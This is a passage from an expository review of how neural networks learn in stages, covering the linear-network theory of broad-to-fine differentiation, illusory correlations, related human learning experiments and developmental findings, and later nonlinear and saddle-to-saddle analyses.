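In the four-item example, half the total squared error is 6 at the start. It would be 2.5 with only the all-items mode learned, 1 with the animal–plant mode added, and 0 at the end. If the starting weights are small enough, the error falls in steps, with a plateau at each of these values.

The plateaus occur because the network passes near saddle points. If a mode's c and d are both exactly zero, changing only one of them has no effect on the output, because the other layer still doesn't transmit the mode. The gradient is therefore zero, and training would never change either value. Raising both together does lower the error, so any small amount of the mode in both layers will eventually grow. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) reviews proofs that, with wide enough hidden layers, the error surface has saddle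 points but no local minima worse than the best solutions where training could get trapped. The error at each saddle point depends on which singular values the network has learned so far.

The stages are more distinct when the starting strength, a₀, is smaller. The rapid part of a mode's rise takes about 2τ/s however small a₀ is, but the wait before it gets longer as a₀ shrinks. With a₀ = 0.001, the stages in the example overlap a good deal. With a₀ = 0.000001, the modes reach half strength later, at 2.8τ, 4.1τ and 6.9τ. When the animal–plant mode is half learned, the canary is 0.93 from the oak and only 0.09 from the salmon, a ratio of about ten, up from 2.6. Wendin and Altafini note that a network starting far from zero learns all the singular values at once.

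The exact solution assumes that the initial weights are already aligned with the modes, but in practice networks start from random weights, which mix the modes. Saxe and colleagues argued that this mixing fades during training and checked this by simulation. In ten runs from different small random weights, on tree-structured data with 10,000 properties, the modes' strengths stayed close to the predicted curves.

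*Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019) later proved this kind of result under weaker assumptions. It showed that a two-layer linear network learns the components one after another in the limit where its starting weights approach zero, whether training proceeds in small discrete steps or in continuous time. A linear model without a hidden layer learns the components simultaneously on the same problem.

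In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) describe how the alignment happens. In their networks, the second layer starts at zero and the first layer has small weights pointing in random directions. Early in training, the directions in which the network responds turn towards the modes of the data, while the outputs stay near zero and the error stays flat. In the limit of very small starting weights, each mode then switches on at a time proportional to 1/(2s), which agrees with the formula for half strength. The network can therefore learn a good deal while the error is flat, and they conclude that the loss alone is a poor guide to how far this process has progressed.

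Their results also show that learning doesn't always happen in distinct stages. When a network has a very large number of modes with closely spaced singular values, it still learns strong modes before weak ones, but the separate steps merge into a continuous progression without plateaus.

### Why broad branches have larger singular values

The theory predicts that the network learns strong modes first, and in the four-item table the broad contrast happens to be the stronger one. To show that broad contrasts are typically stronger in hierarchical data, Saxe and colleagues described such data in general terms, using a process that loosely imitates evolution.

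A dataset of items and their properties can be generated from a tree whose leaves are the items. Each property starts at the root as +1 (present) or −1 (absent), with equal probability. This value passes down every branch, with a small probability of reversing at each link, and the value that reaches each leaf determines whether that item has the property. For example, "can move" might start as +1, flip on the branch to the plants, and reach the canary and the salmon unchanged. Each property is generated independently, and items with a more recent common ancestor tend to have more properties in common.

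In a tree with the same four items and a reversal probability of 0.1, the average product of two items' values over many properties is 0.64 for the canary and the salmon, which are two links apart. It is 0.41 for the canary and the oak, which are four links apart, and 1 for an item with itself. The earlier sums become 1 + 0.64 − 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.82 for the animal–plant contrast and 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 for the bird–fish contrast. The singular values are proportional to the square roots of these sums, 0.91 and 0.60, so the network learns the broad contrast about one and a half times as fast as the fine one.

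The broad contrast is larger than the fine one whenever the salmon is more like the canary than the plants are, which is what it means for the data to follow the tree. This doesn't depend on the value 0.1. The salmon's term is subtracted in the fine contrast but added in the broad one, which raises the total by twice 0.64. The broad contrast also subtracts a term for each of the two plants, which lowers the total by twice 0.41.

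Saxe and colleagues derived the singular values at every level of larger trees in which all nodes at a given level have the same number of branches, and showed that these values decrease from the root down. The contrasts among items match the branches exactly, so the mode that separates birds from fish is zero for every plant and doesn't distinguish one bird from another. The formula agreed well with the singular values of a simulated six-level tree with only 200 properties.

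If each node has many branches, the time to learn a level grows roughly with the square root of the number of nodes at that level. Each finer level then takes longer to learn than the one before it, by about the same factor each time.

### What the proofs cover

The formula for a(t) holds for any table of properties, hierarchical or not, and modes with larger singular values are always learned sooner. It is exact for a linear network with one hidden layer that starts with balanced, unmixed weights and learns in vanishingly small steps from uncorrelated, equally strong inputs. In practice, the learning rate has to be well below 1/s for the strongest mode, which is about 0.38 in the example. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) lists much the same conditions for the modes to develop independently and adds that the desired outputs must be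 free of random error.

The result about trees holds in the limit of many properties, each generated independently by the branching process. Together, the two results prove that a linear network trained under these conditions must separate broad groups before fine ones. Saxe and colleagues call progressive differentiation "an inevitable consequence of deep learning dynamics" for hierarchically structured data. That is right for data generated this way, but the proof does not cover everything people would call a hierarchy. Whether a real set of items behaves this way depends on its singular values, which can be calculated from the data.

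Any set of equally strong input patterns at right angles to one another gives exactly the same time course as a separate input unit for each item. Real inputs are usually correlated, as when different birds look alike. In the published version of their paper, Saxe and colleagues found that, in a special case, such correlations speed up learning when they align with the distinctions the task requires and slow it down when they don't.

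The proof doesn't cover Rogers and McClelland's network, which has units with S-shaped activation functions, a second hidden layer, extra inputs for the relations, and starting weights that weren't especially small. It shares the linear solution's forking paths, which is good evidence that the same mechanism is at work, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

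## Why do learners pass through mistakes they were never taught, and do people make them too?

Whenever the four-item network receives the salmon as input, the target for "can fly" is zero, but its output for "salmon can fly" climbs to about 0.38 during training before falling back to zero. Saxe and colleagues call such temporary false predictions illusory correlations. They interest psychologists because children also hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, which is hard to explain if children simply collect facts one at a time.

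### How a false prediction rises and falls

Once the network has learned all three modes, the all-items mode contributes +0.25 to its output for "salmon can fly", the animal–plant mode +0.25 and the bird–fish mode −0.5. These add up to zero, the correct answer. The network learns the two modes with positive contributions first because they have larger singular values.

The table shows the outputs for three items when every mode starts at a strength of 0.001.

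| Time (in τ) | Canary can fly | Salmon can fly | Oak can fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.49 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 2.15 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 2.60 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 3.45 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The salmon's output peaks below 0.5 because the bird–fish mode starts to grow before the animal–plant mode has finished. With a starting strength of 0.000001, the stages overlap less and the peak is 0.48. The peak approaches 0.5 as the starting weights shrink towards zero.

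The output for every one of the 16 zeros in the property table, not only the salmon's, rises and then falls, because the all-items mode makes a positive contribution that later modes cancel. The output for "oak can move", for example, peaks at about 0.31.

It may seem odd that a procedure designed to reduce error can make an answer worse. But backpropagation reduces the total error over all items and properties, and one error can grow if others shrink by more. Suppose the network has learned only the all-items mode and now adds the animal–plant mode. Its outputs for "can fly" change like this:

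| Item | Target | Output before | Output after | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.19 |
| Oak | 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Rose | 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

The salmon's error goes up, but the total error for this property falls by 0.25, and the errors for "move" and "roots" disappear. Raising only the canary's output would reduce the error further, but the network can't do that quickly yet because the bird–fish mode, which would separate the two animals, is still weak.

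A network without a hidden layer doesn't make the mistake of activating "can fly" for salmon if each item has its own input unit. It learns each association independently, and the target for "salmon can fly" is always zero, so the weight between the two stays at zero if it starts there. Saxe and colleagues proved that every output in such a network moves steadily towards its correct value.

### The average answer comes first

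A network can also go through an earlier phase in which it gives nearly the same answer to every input. The best single answer is again the average of the targets, but over all the items. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) study this answer in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* and call it the optimal constant solution. With the four items, its values are 1 for "grow", 0.5 for "move" and "roots", and 0.25 for each of the other four properties.

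The all-items mode alone produces exactly these outputs. In the example, though, the animal–plant mode is already half learned when the all-items mode is nearly complete, so the network never gives a purely constant answer. Trainable biases change this. A bias is a constant added to a unit's summed input, so it acts like a weight from an input unit that is always on. Every training example therefore changes it, while only the canary example changes the weights from the canary's input unit.

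Adding trainable biases to the hidden layer of the four-item network raises the singular value of the all-items mode from 2.65 to 5.92 and does not change the other modes. The all-items mode then reaches half its final strength at about 0.6τ instead of 1.5τ. At 1τ, the output for "can fly" is between 0.24 and 0.26 for all four items, compared with below 0.03 for all four without the biases.

This happens even if the biases start at zero, because the effect depends on how quickly training can change them. Biases on the output units act even sooner, since their changes don't have to pass through weights that start small. Rubruck and colleagues proved that a linear network learns the constant solution first if every pair of items has something in common in both inputs and targets, and if no item has more in common with the rest than any other does. A bias gives all the items a shared input,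 so the inputs meet the first condition.

Trainable output biases can also cause false predictions in a network without a hidden layer. When we train such a network on the four items, its output for "salmon can fly" rises to about 0.13 before it falls, but its output for "oak can fly" follows exactly the same curve. The network learns how common flying is, and its output for flying is never higher for the salmon than for the oak. The network with a hidden layer does produce a higher output for the salmon, because it temporarily gives the salmon the properties of animals in general.

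Rubruck and colleagues also looked for the constant solution in convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters at every position. They kept the hierarchical targets and replaced the eight input units with pictures of handwritten digits from eight classes. Early in training, the outputs hardly depended on the picture and came close to the average of the targets. Further experiments with small photographs, pictures of faces and other error measures gave similar results.

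These networks approached the constant solution, the average, even when the researchers removed all the bias terms. Rubruck and colleagues suspected that the images had the same effect as bias terms, because images of different digits have a lot in common. To test this, they placed each class of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped. The networks then stopped approaching the constant solution. The photographs and faces contained a similar shared component, so a phase like this is probably common when networks learn from real images.

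### Do people start with the average?

Rubruck and colleagues tested people on the same kind of task, using eight pictures of planets as the inputs and pictures of plants as the properties. Each planet had three plants. The participants didn't know that the plants formed a hierarchy, with some belonging to several planets and others to only one.

On each trial, a participant saw a planet and pressed three buttons to choose its plants. The screen then showed the correct answer, and after a mistake the participant had to repeat the trial until all three choices were right. The buttons changed position every time. Ten people trained for three days, completing 176 trials in about an hour each day.

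The researchers measured how often participants correctly avoided pressing plants that didn't belong to a planet, separately for each level of the hierarchy. Random pressing gives the same score at every level. Someone who relies on how common each plant is across all planets will press the most widespread plants even for planets where they don't belong, so the score at the broadest level should drop at first.

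It did drop in people. It also dropped in the convolutional networks and in linear networks with biases, once the researchers converted the networks' outputs into three random choices weighted by those outputs. Linear networks without biases learned the task without the drop, so the task doesn't force learners to make this mistake. The differences between levels also changed over the three days (p = 0.006). A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

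The replication partly makes up for the weakness of a ten-person study. But the score measures which buttons people press, and someone who has to press three buttons without knowing the answer would do well to choose the ones that are most often correct. Someone guessing deliberately could therefore produce the same drop as a learner whose internal representations are still undifferentiated. Rubruck and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the human pattern comes from something like a bias term or from similarities between the pictures.

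### Rules before exceptions

A better test of illusory correlations would show people wrongly extending a group's properties to a particular item despite repeated correction. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, where they asked 207 people to classify cartoon bugs as good or bad. The bugs differed in wings, antennae and body pattern, with two versions of each, making eight bugs in all. One feature gave the right answer for six bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial.

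Half of the bugs were good and half were bad, and there was one exception of each kind. Someone who always gave the same answer would be right about the exceptions half the time. A learner who scores below 50% on the exceptions must be applying the rule to them.

In the first 48 trials, the 63 people who saw the bugs in mixed order classified only 44 percent of the exceptions correctly. By the third block of 48 trials, 48 percent of these people were following the simple rule alone, and 25 percent had learned the exceptions as well. Their reaction times were consistent with this pattern. At first, participants classified exceptions as quickly as the other bugs, but from the third block onwards they took about 8 to 11 percent longer on exceptions, as if they now had to treat them separately.

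The researchers also trained one small network with 32 hidden units on each participant's exact sequence of 240 trials. All 63 networks in the mixed-order condition fell below chance on the exceptions early in training. In the hidden layer, the eight bugs first spread out almost entirely along a single direction, with the exceptions on the side where the rule would put them. The two exceptions moved apart later. The networks' learning curves closely resembled the participants', but the researchers had chosen the learning rate, noise level and rate of random responses to match average human accuracy, so the early dip is better evidence than the similarity of the curves.

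Some people never got past this mistake, which the linear theory doesn't predict. In the final test, 30 percent of the mixed-order group were still using only the rule. Introducing the exceptions gradually helped. In a second group, which saw no exceptions in the first block and then a growing share of them, 65 percent learned both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 44 percent in the mixed-order group. When the exceptions came first and gradually disappeared, only 19 percent learned both.

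Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues think that learning a simple rule compresses the hidden representation, leaving too little activity in the directions needed for the exceptions. They tested this with another 1,027 people, who first learned to classify a different set of bugs. One group needed only one feature to do this, and the other had to combine two. Introducing the exceptions gradually then raised the share who mastered the main task from 42 to 79 percent in the one-feature group, and from 51 to 73 percent in the two-feature group.

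Networks showed a similar difference, which disappeared when the researchers froze the hidden layer and trained only the output weights. This is good evidence that the hidden representation causes the effect in networks. The human evidence is less direct because the researchers inferred people's representations from their choices and reaction times.

### From broad concepts to fine ones in children

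Adults in these experiments learn for a few hours at most, but Rogers and McClelland built their models to explain changes that take children years. In the 1970s, the psychologist Frank Keil asked children which statements make sense for which kinds of thing. Younger children drew only the broadest of the distinctions that older children drew.

Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough found signs of the same order in infants too young to talk. In experiments from 1993, they handed infants aged 7 to 11 months a series of toys from one category, then a toy from another, and watched whether the infants examined the new one for longer. The infants distinguished animals from vehicles, and even birds from similar-looking aeroplanes, but not dogs from fish.

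Children also become more selective about how far they extend a new fact. A young child who hears that canaries are warm-blooded may extend this to very different animals, while an older child extends it only to close relatives of the canary. Saxe and colleagues derived the same narrowing from the linear network. Suppose we teach a partly trained network a new property of the canary by changing only the weights from its hidden layer to a new output unit. For any other item j, the new output is then

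h_canary · h_j / ‖h_canary‖²

The numerator multiplies the two hidden patterns coordinate by coordinate and sums the products, and the denominator is the squared length of the canary's pattern. In the four-item example at 2.15τ, the network extends the new property to the salmon at a strength of 0.92 and to the oak at 0.48. By the end of training, these values are 0.37 and 0.14. The new fact spreads less widely after more training because the hidden patterns have moved apart.

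The best-known false belief in this literature is children's belief that worms have bones, which Susan Carey described in her 1985 book on conceptual change in childhood. Children are unlikely to have heard this from anyone or seen it. A network could make this mistake in the same way as "salmon can fly", by assigning worms a property common among the other animals in its training data when it has not yet learned how worms differ from them.

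In Carey's alternative account, young children understand other animals largely by comparison with people, and later reorganise this knowledge around how bodies work. Both accounts predict that young children will make the mistake and older ones won't. The network account also predicts that the mistaken belief should grow before it fades, and that it should fade at about the time the child learns the other things that set worms apart, because a single mode encodes all of them. Comparing a younger group with an older one can reveal only the decline, so to test these additional predictions, researchers would need to follow the same children over time and ask about several properties at once.

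### Losing knowledge in the reverse order

In semantic dementia, a disease in which the front parts of the brain's temporal lobes waste away, people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, usually starting with the details. A patient who once recognised a canary may later call it a bird, and then just an animal. Some patients draw ducks with four legs, a feature common among other animals.

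Rogers and McClelland simulated this by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the representation layer of a fully trained network. The network first lost the properties that distinguish the canary from the robin, and it kept the properties common to all the animals the longest. Similar items have nearby patterns, so a little noise can make the canary's pattern look like the robin's, but it takes more to make it look like a fish's. With a little noise, the network can therefore lose "can sing" but keep "has wings", which is true of both birds.

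The simulation supports the idea that one set of graded representations can explain both how children gain knowledge and how patients lose it. But adding noise doesn't reverse training, and the mathematics of the linear network doesn't guarantee that the last things learned will be the first lost. In the trained four-item network, equal noise in every direction of the hidden pattern disturbs "can move" about 14 percent more than "can fly". The order of loss must therefore depend on something this small example lacks, perhaps the way S-shaped output units level off near 0 and 1, or the larger number of close neighbours that each item has in a bigger dataset.

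### Why do children say "bird" before "animal"?

The way people use names is the most obvious difficulty for a theory in which broad distinctions come first. Psychologists call categories such as "bird" and "dog" the basic level, between broad ones such as "animal" and narrow ones such as "robin". People learn basic-level names sooner, prefer to use them, and are quicker to confirm that a picture shows a bird than that it shows an animal. From Rogers and McClelland's eight-item data, we would expect people to learn names in the opposite order, because "animal" corresponds to the strongest contrast in the data.

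In the early 1990s, Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and colleagues also tested infants too young to speak. After seeing pictures of cats, three- and four-month-olds looked longer at a picture of a dog than at one of another cat. Mandler replies that infants can tell pictures apart by appearance without having concepts of the animals. This may be right, but it makes the broad-to-fine claim harder to test, because researchers have to decide which behaviour counts as evidence of a concept.

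Saxe and colleagues reply that most evidence for the basic level comes from naming tasks at later ages, so that evidence is compatible with infants learning broad distinctions before fine ones. They also repeat Rogers and McClelland's point that people use some names more often than others. A child who hears "bird" every day and "animal" once a week may learn to say "bird" first, even if the child's internal representations separated animals from plants long before birds from fish.

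Frequency can't be the whole explanation because, as Saxe and colleagues acknowledge, people often learn the basic level first even in experiments with invented categories, where the researchers control how often each name appears. They answer that basic categories can have larger singular values than broad ones if they differ strongly enough from one another.

That condition is strict. Counting shared properties, as was done to find the singular values in the four-item example, shows that a symmetrical tree gives the basic level the advantage only if two kinds of animal, such as birds and fish, are less alike than an animal and a plant. An experimenter can easily invent categories like that, but living things seem unlikely to fit the pattern. For real animals and plants, the argument from naming and frequency looks stronger.

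### Are concepts more than correlations?

In 2008, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a summary of Rogers and McClelland's book alongside responses from other researchers. One of the harshest, Marcus and Keil's *Concepts, correlations, and some challenges for connectionist cognition* (2008), called the models "seriously underconstrained, importantly incomplete". The models were supposed to explain Keil's own findings about children.

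Rogers and McClelland (2008) replied in *A simple model from a powerful framework that spans levels of analysis* that the main themes of the commentaries applied to connectionist modelling in general as well as to their own theory. Later mathematical work answers part of the complaint more specifically. The property table and the small starting weights of a linear network determine the order of learning, so once these are fixed, researchers can't adjust the order to fit the results. But they still choose the properties, and the theory doesn't specify which ones a child learns from.

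Mandler was more favourable. In *Some suggested additions to the semantic cognition model* (2008), she praised the account of early concepts but argued that it needed to include biases in infants' attention and distinguish fast learning from slow. Rogers and McClelland's wider theory already included fast learning, which it assigned to the hippocampus, a brain region that can store a single experience. Mandler also asked why people become able to report some of the patterns they have learned and not others. This question is harder to answer because nothing in the network corresponds to the difference between using information and being able to report it.

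Another commentary, *Time for a re-think* (2008), recommended rational models instead, which start from the conclusions a learner ought to draw from the available evidence. Saxe and colleagues grant that these models, especially those based on Bayesian probability, make it clearer what the learner is computing, but object that they don't explain how a network of neurons could extract abstract concepts from a stream of examples. The two approaches needn't conflict, since rational models can describe what learners ought to conclude and network models can describe how they get there.

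The deepest disagreement is with psychologists who see concepts as parts of informal theories about the world. In one study, Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk. Younger children tended to say it was now a skunk, while older ones said it was still a raccoon. On the theory-based view, the older children have learned that an animal's parentage and insides explain what it is, so they can discount its appearance.

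Rogers and McClelland argue that coherent covariation, the tendency of certain properties to occur together, can explain much of how learners come to weight some properties more than others. In their simulations, the network learned to give a property more weight for some kinds of things than for others, depending on which other properties it predicted for that kind. By that reasoning, parentage should come to outweigh fur because it predicts so many other properties.

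This could explain why some properties count for more than others. It doesn't explain how a child knows that wings help a bird fly and that flying doesn't give it wings, because a correlation is the same in both directions. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their own model has this limit, and say that working out causal structure is one of the abilities that need more complex nonlinear processing.

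## Does the same process occur in nonlinear networks?

The learning equations for a linear network can be solved exactly because they split into a separate pair for each mode. They no longer split this way when the hidden units are nonlinear, for example when they have an S-shaped function, and theorists have solved the nonlinear equations exactly only for a few simple networks. Some have therefore reduced the problem to two inputs, while others have looked for properties of training that many kinds of network share.

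### Two inputs

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, divide a deep network into two parts at one of its hidden layers. The encoder, made up of the layers before that point, turns an input into a hidden pattern, and the decoder turns the hidden pattern into an output. They assume that the network is large and flexible enough for both parts to behave like arbitrary smooth functions. A smooth function is nearly linear over a short distance, so if two inputs have similar hidden patterns, a few numbers are enough to describe how the pair behaves.

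For a network with one output, let X be the squared distance between the two inputs and H the squared distance between their hidden patterns. Let y be the difference between their targets and p the difference between the outputs that the network currently gives. The model is then

dH/dt = (X/τ_h) · p · (y − p)

dp/dt = ½ · (y − p) · (H/τ_y + X·p²/(τ_h·H))

(Networks with several outputs need a third variable, for how well the difference between the outputs lines up with the difference between the targets.)

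If the targets differ, the hidden patterns move apart while p lies between 0 and y, and they stop when the outputs are as far apart as the targets. If the targets agree, y is zero and the first equation becomes dH/dt = −(X/τ_h)·p², so the patterns move together while the outputs still differ. Van Rossem and Saxe explain this attraction with a case where the network already gives the right output for one of the two inputs. Moving the second input's hidden pattern towards the first's is then a quick way to correct the second output.

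The second equation expresses the mutual dependence that Rogers and McClelland described in words. The decoder's contribution, H/τ_y, is small unless the hidden patterns already differ, and the encoder's contribution, the other term in the bracket, is small unless the decoder already responds to that difference. When both contributions start small, the patterns stay close together for a while and then separate quickly.

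Van Rossem and Saxe get these equations by assuming that training acts directly on the slopes of the encoder and decoder, not by deriving them from the network's actual weights. They represent everything else about the network with two constants, the effective learning rates 1/τ_h and 1/τ_y, which they fit to each network. To predict the loss, they also fit a third constant.

With small starting weights, the final squared distance between the hidden patterns is

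H = √(τ_y/τ_h) · (distance between inputs) · (distance between targets)

The model has the same mathematics as a small linear network, so we can compare it with the four-item example. With equal learning rates, the model puts the canary 1.41 from the salmon and 1.68 from the oak. The exact distances in the network that learned all four items are 1.41 and 1.65.

The model predicts timing less accurately. It predicts that the canary will begin to separate from the oak 1.41 times as fast as from the salmon, but in the full network the animal–plant mode grows 1.73 times as fast as the bird–fish mode. The difference arises because errors on the salmon and the rose also help separate animals from plants. With only two inputs, the model can't represent groups within groups, so it explains why representations separate but can't by itself produce a sequence of broad and fine distinctions.

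### How well does the two-input model fit?

The main test used a network with 20 hidden layers of 500 leaky ReLU units each, which pass on positive sums unchanged and shrink negative ones. After van Rossem and Saxe fitted the two constants, the model closely matched the distance between the hidden patterns and the difference between the outputs throughout training. It also worked for networks with convolutional layers, connections that skip layers, and several other activation functions, including an S-shaped one. In a harder test than fitting a curve, van Rossem and Saxe fitted the constants at one pair of input and target distances and could extrapolate to the final hidden distances for others.

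The model's assumptions matter. On the exclusive-or task, the 20-layer network merged each pair of inputs with the same target, as the model predicts for small starting weights, but a two-layer network merged only one of the two pairs. Even in the 20-layer network, the model was accurate only in the second half of the layers. Small weights shrink the distance between two patterns at every layer, so only the later layers start with patterns close enough for the linear approximation to hold.

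van Rossem and Saxe also trained a four-layer network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and followed one zero and one one. The pair still behaved roughly as the model predicts, although the network was learning thousands of other images at the same time. Across the first 100 images, the correlation between predicted and actual final distances was 0.70, after an adjustment for sets of predicted distances that no real points could have. It fell to 0.51 when they left out the blocks of the table that compare images of the same digit. The model therefore captures something about how different digits relate to each other, but most of that structure must come from elsewhere. van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend it to large datasets.

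### Patterns that move apart and then merge

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) applied the same reasoning to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update the same hidden layer after each symbol. The task was streaming parity, in which the network had to output 1 if a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones and 0 if it contained an even number. One network had 100 hidden units and trained on every string of up to ten symbols.

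The representation of a string is the hidden pattern after its last symbol. If two strings lead to the same pattern, the network responds identically to anything that follows them. Parity needs only two patterns, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far".

Before reaching these two, the network gave every string its own pattern, so that the patterns formed a complete branching tree. Around the time the training error reached zero, patterns began to merge, until only a finite set remained and each new symbol led from one pattern in the set to another. The network then gave correct answers for strings far longer than any in training, up to the 10,000 symbols that van Rossem and Saxe tested.

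The model predicts that two patterns will merge only if their strings have the same target after every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition. Pairs that meet it may still not merge, because the decoder may learn to ignore the difference between two patterns before they come together. The error then disappears, and training stops moving them closer. In the model, merging therefore also requires small starting weights, plenty of continuations in the training data, and strings long enough for the small weights to have brought their patterns close together. Many pairs with matching targets never merged, and the network ended up with far more than two patterns. Van Rossem and Saxe recovered the two-pattern solution by combining the redundant patterns with a standard algorithm.

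The early tree was a problem for the original model, in which the distance between two agreeing patterns can only shrink. Van Rossem and Saxe extended the model to let the two patterns drift at different speeds, so that one can outpace the other and the pair can move apart before merging. They found the same behaviour in the trained network, more often in pairs whose speeds differed more. They suggest it may explain the tree.

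In the semantic networks, items start with similar hidden patterns and separate when the task requires it. Here, strings that were equivalent for the task also separated, and some stayed apart. A large distance between two hidden patterns therefore doesn't show that the task requires the network to distinguish the inputs, especially midway through training.

The recurrent results also held for similar, randomly generated tasks and for units with an S-shaped function. The evidence for transformers, the architecture behind large language models, is weaker. In a one-layer transformer that learned subtraction with remainders, van Rossem and Saxe found no clear mergers in the hidden patterns, but they did find mergers in the attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each position in a sequence draws on the others.

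### Narrow solutions inside wide networks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) bases its theory on the network's architecture, which the two-input model leaves out. It treats a layer as a sum of contributions from interchangeable units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. What counts as a unit depends on the type of layer.

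| Layer | One unit | What increases during training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A hidden neuron | Rank, the number of independent modes that the layer carries |
| ReLU | A hidden neuron, which outputs zero when its summed input is negative | Number of kinks in the function that the network computes |
| Convolutional | A kernel, a small filter applied at every position | Number of distinct kernels |
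| Self-attention | An attention head, which combines information from different positions | Number of heads in use |

The number of effective units is the number of units in the smallest network of the same type that computes the same function. For example, a layer of 100 neurons has only one effective unit if all its neurons respond in proportion to one another.

The theory starts with the best solution a narrow network can find. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has finished training, so the gradient is zero, but it still makes errors because one neuron isn't enough. We can build a two-neuron network with the same outputs by copying the neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights between the copies, say 30 percent to one and 70 percent to the other. Each gradient in the new network either equals a gradient in the old network or is a fixed fraction of it, so all of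 them are still zero. The wider network could do better, but gradient descent starting from exactly these weights would never change them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that every such resting point of a narrow network has a counterpart, called an embedded fixed point, in any wider network of the same type, whatever the depth or training data. Shun-ichi Amari and Kenji Fukumizu had found some of these points in two-layer networks in 2000. The new proof adds others, which are the ones that linear and ReLU networks visit during training. Under mild conditions, embedded fixed points are saddle points.

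A second theorem concerns the paths between these points. Rumelhart and colleagues needed random starting weights because identical units stay identical during training, and Zhang and colleagues generalise this fact. Units with zero weights stay at zero if zero weights give zero output, ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional, and linear units whose weights are combinations of one another stay that way. Each of these patterns defines an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that training can't leave once the weights are exactly in it. A network on such a manifold behaves like a narrower network throughout training.

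Together, the theorems suggest how learning could proceed in stages. A network near a saddle with one effective unit moves away along a manifold with two effective units, approaches the best solution available there, and slows down because that solution is another saddle. It then moves away along a manifold with three. Zhang and colleagues call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The theorems establish that the saddles and paths exist in networks of any depth, but not that training follows these paths, because a network with random weights is never exactly on a manifold.

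### Two reasons why learning comes in stages

To find out when it does, Zhang and colleagues analysed two-layer networks that start with very small weights. They found two separate mechanisms.

One kind of separation is between directions, as in the mode-by-mode learning of linear networks, and the data determine how fast each direction grows. Early in training, all the hidden units turn towards the strongest mode because it grows fastest. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the weights start at a small size ε, then by the time they are large along the strongest mode, their components in other directions are only of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values. In the four-item example these are 2.65 and 1.73, so the other components are roughly 0.09 for a starting size of 0.001 and roughly 0.008 for 0.000001. The layer then has approximately one effective unit,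 although all of its neurons are active.

The other mechanism is a separation between units, which depends on their initial weights. It occurs when a unit's response depends on products of its incoming weights, as in an attention head, where two sets of weights (called keys and queries) multiply each other. Growth of this kind resembles the equation dv/dt = v², whose solution is

v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t)

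Suppose two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008. The first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is only 0.038, so a 25 percent lead has become a 26-fold difference. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the lead would have stayed at 25 percent. One head therefore grows large in the first stage while the rest remain close to zero, and then a second head grows in the same way.

In the 2026 conference version, Zhang and colleagues add that separation caused by the data leads to low-rank weights, while separation caused by the starting weights leads to sparse ones. A low-rank solution spreads each mode over many neurons, so examining one neuron at a time would reveal little. A sparse solution puts each new piece of the function in a single neuron.

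The two mechanisms imply different responses to changes in the network, and simulations matched these predictions. Adding hidden neurons to a linear network hardly changed its loss curve, but adding heads to a simplified attention layer shortened its plateaus, because the gap between the largest and second-largest random starting values shrinks as the number of values grows.

Zhang and colleagues prove their result about directions only for the initial growth away from zero. They argue informally that the same thing happens at each later saddle, and they rely on simulations for deeper networks. They also conjecture that ReLU networks separate by direction, because a ReLU is linear on either side of its kink.

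In simulations with real images, two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units learned to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart, and their loss fell in two steps. A different singular value of the first-layer weights grew at each step, while the third largest stayed close to zero, so the networks were using the equivalent of about two of their 1,000 hidden units. The plateau between the steps was longer for threes and fives than for zeros and ones. In the linear network, the singular value that governs this plateau was 1.38 for threes and fives and 3.90 for zeros and ones, as we would expect if weaker modes take longer to learn.

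The theory has the most trouble with S-shaped units, the kind used when this line of research began. One example is tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1. A tanh network with small weights is almost linear, so its units also turn towards one direction at first. But doubling the input to a tanh unit doesn't double its output, so a group of units with proportional weights isn't equivalent to a single unit, and no manifold keeps the network behaving like a narrow one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. Rogers and McClelland's units were also S-shaped, but gave an output of 0.5 rather than zero when their input was zero. Their simulations did learn in stages, but the theory of embedded saddles doesn't explain those stages.

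### Leaving the first saddle in a deep network

Theory for deep nonlinear networks has so far concentrated on the first saddle, where all the weights are zero. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) show in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that near this point the relative sizes of the weights settle before the weights become large, so the network leaves the saddle in a nearly fixed direction. They prove that in the fastest escape direction, the later layers are approximately rank one. For layer ℓ, counting from the input, the share of the squared singular values outside the largest one is at most a constant divided by roughly √ℓ. The ReLUs in these later layers also have little effect, because most of their input is positive.

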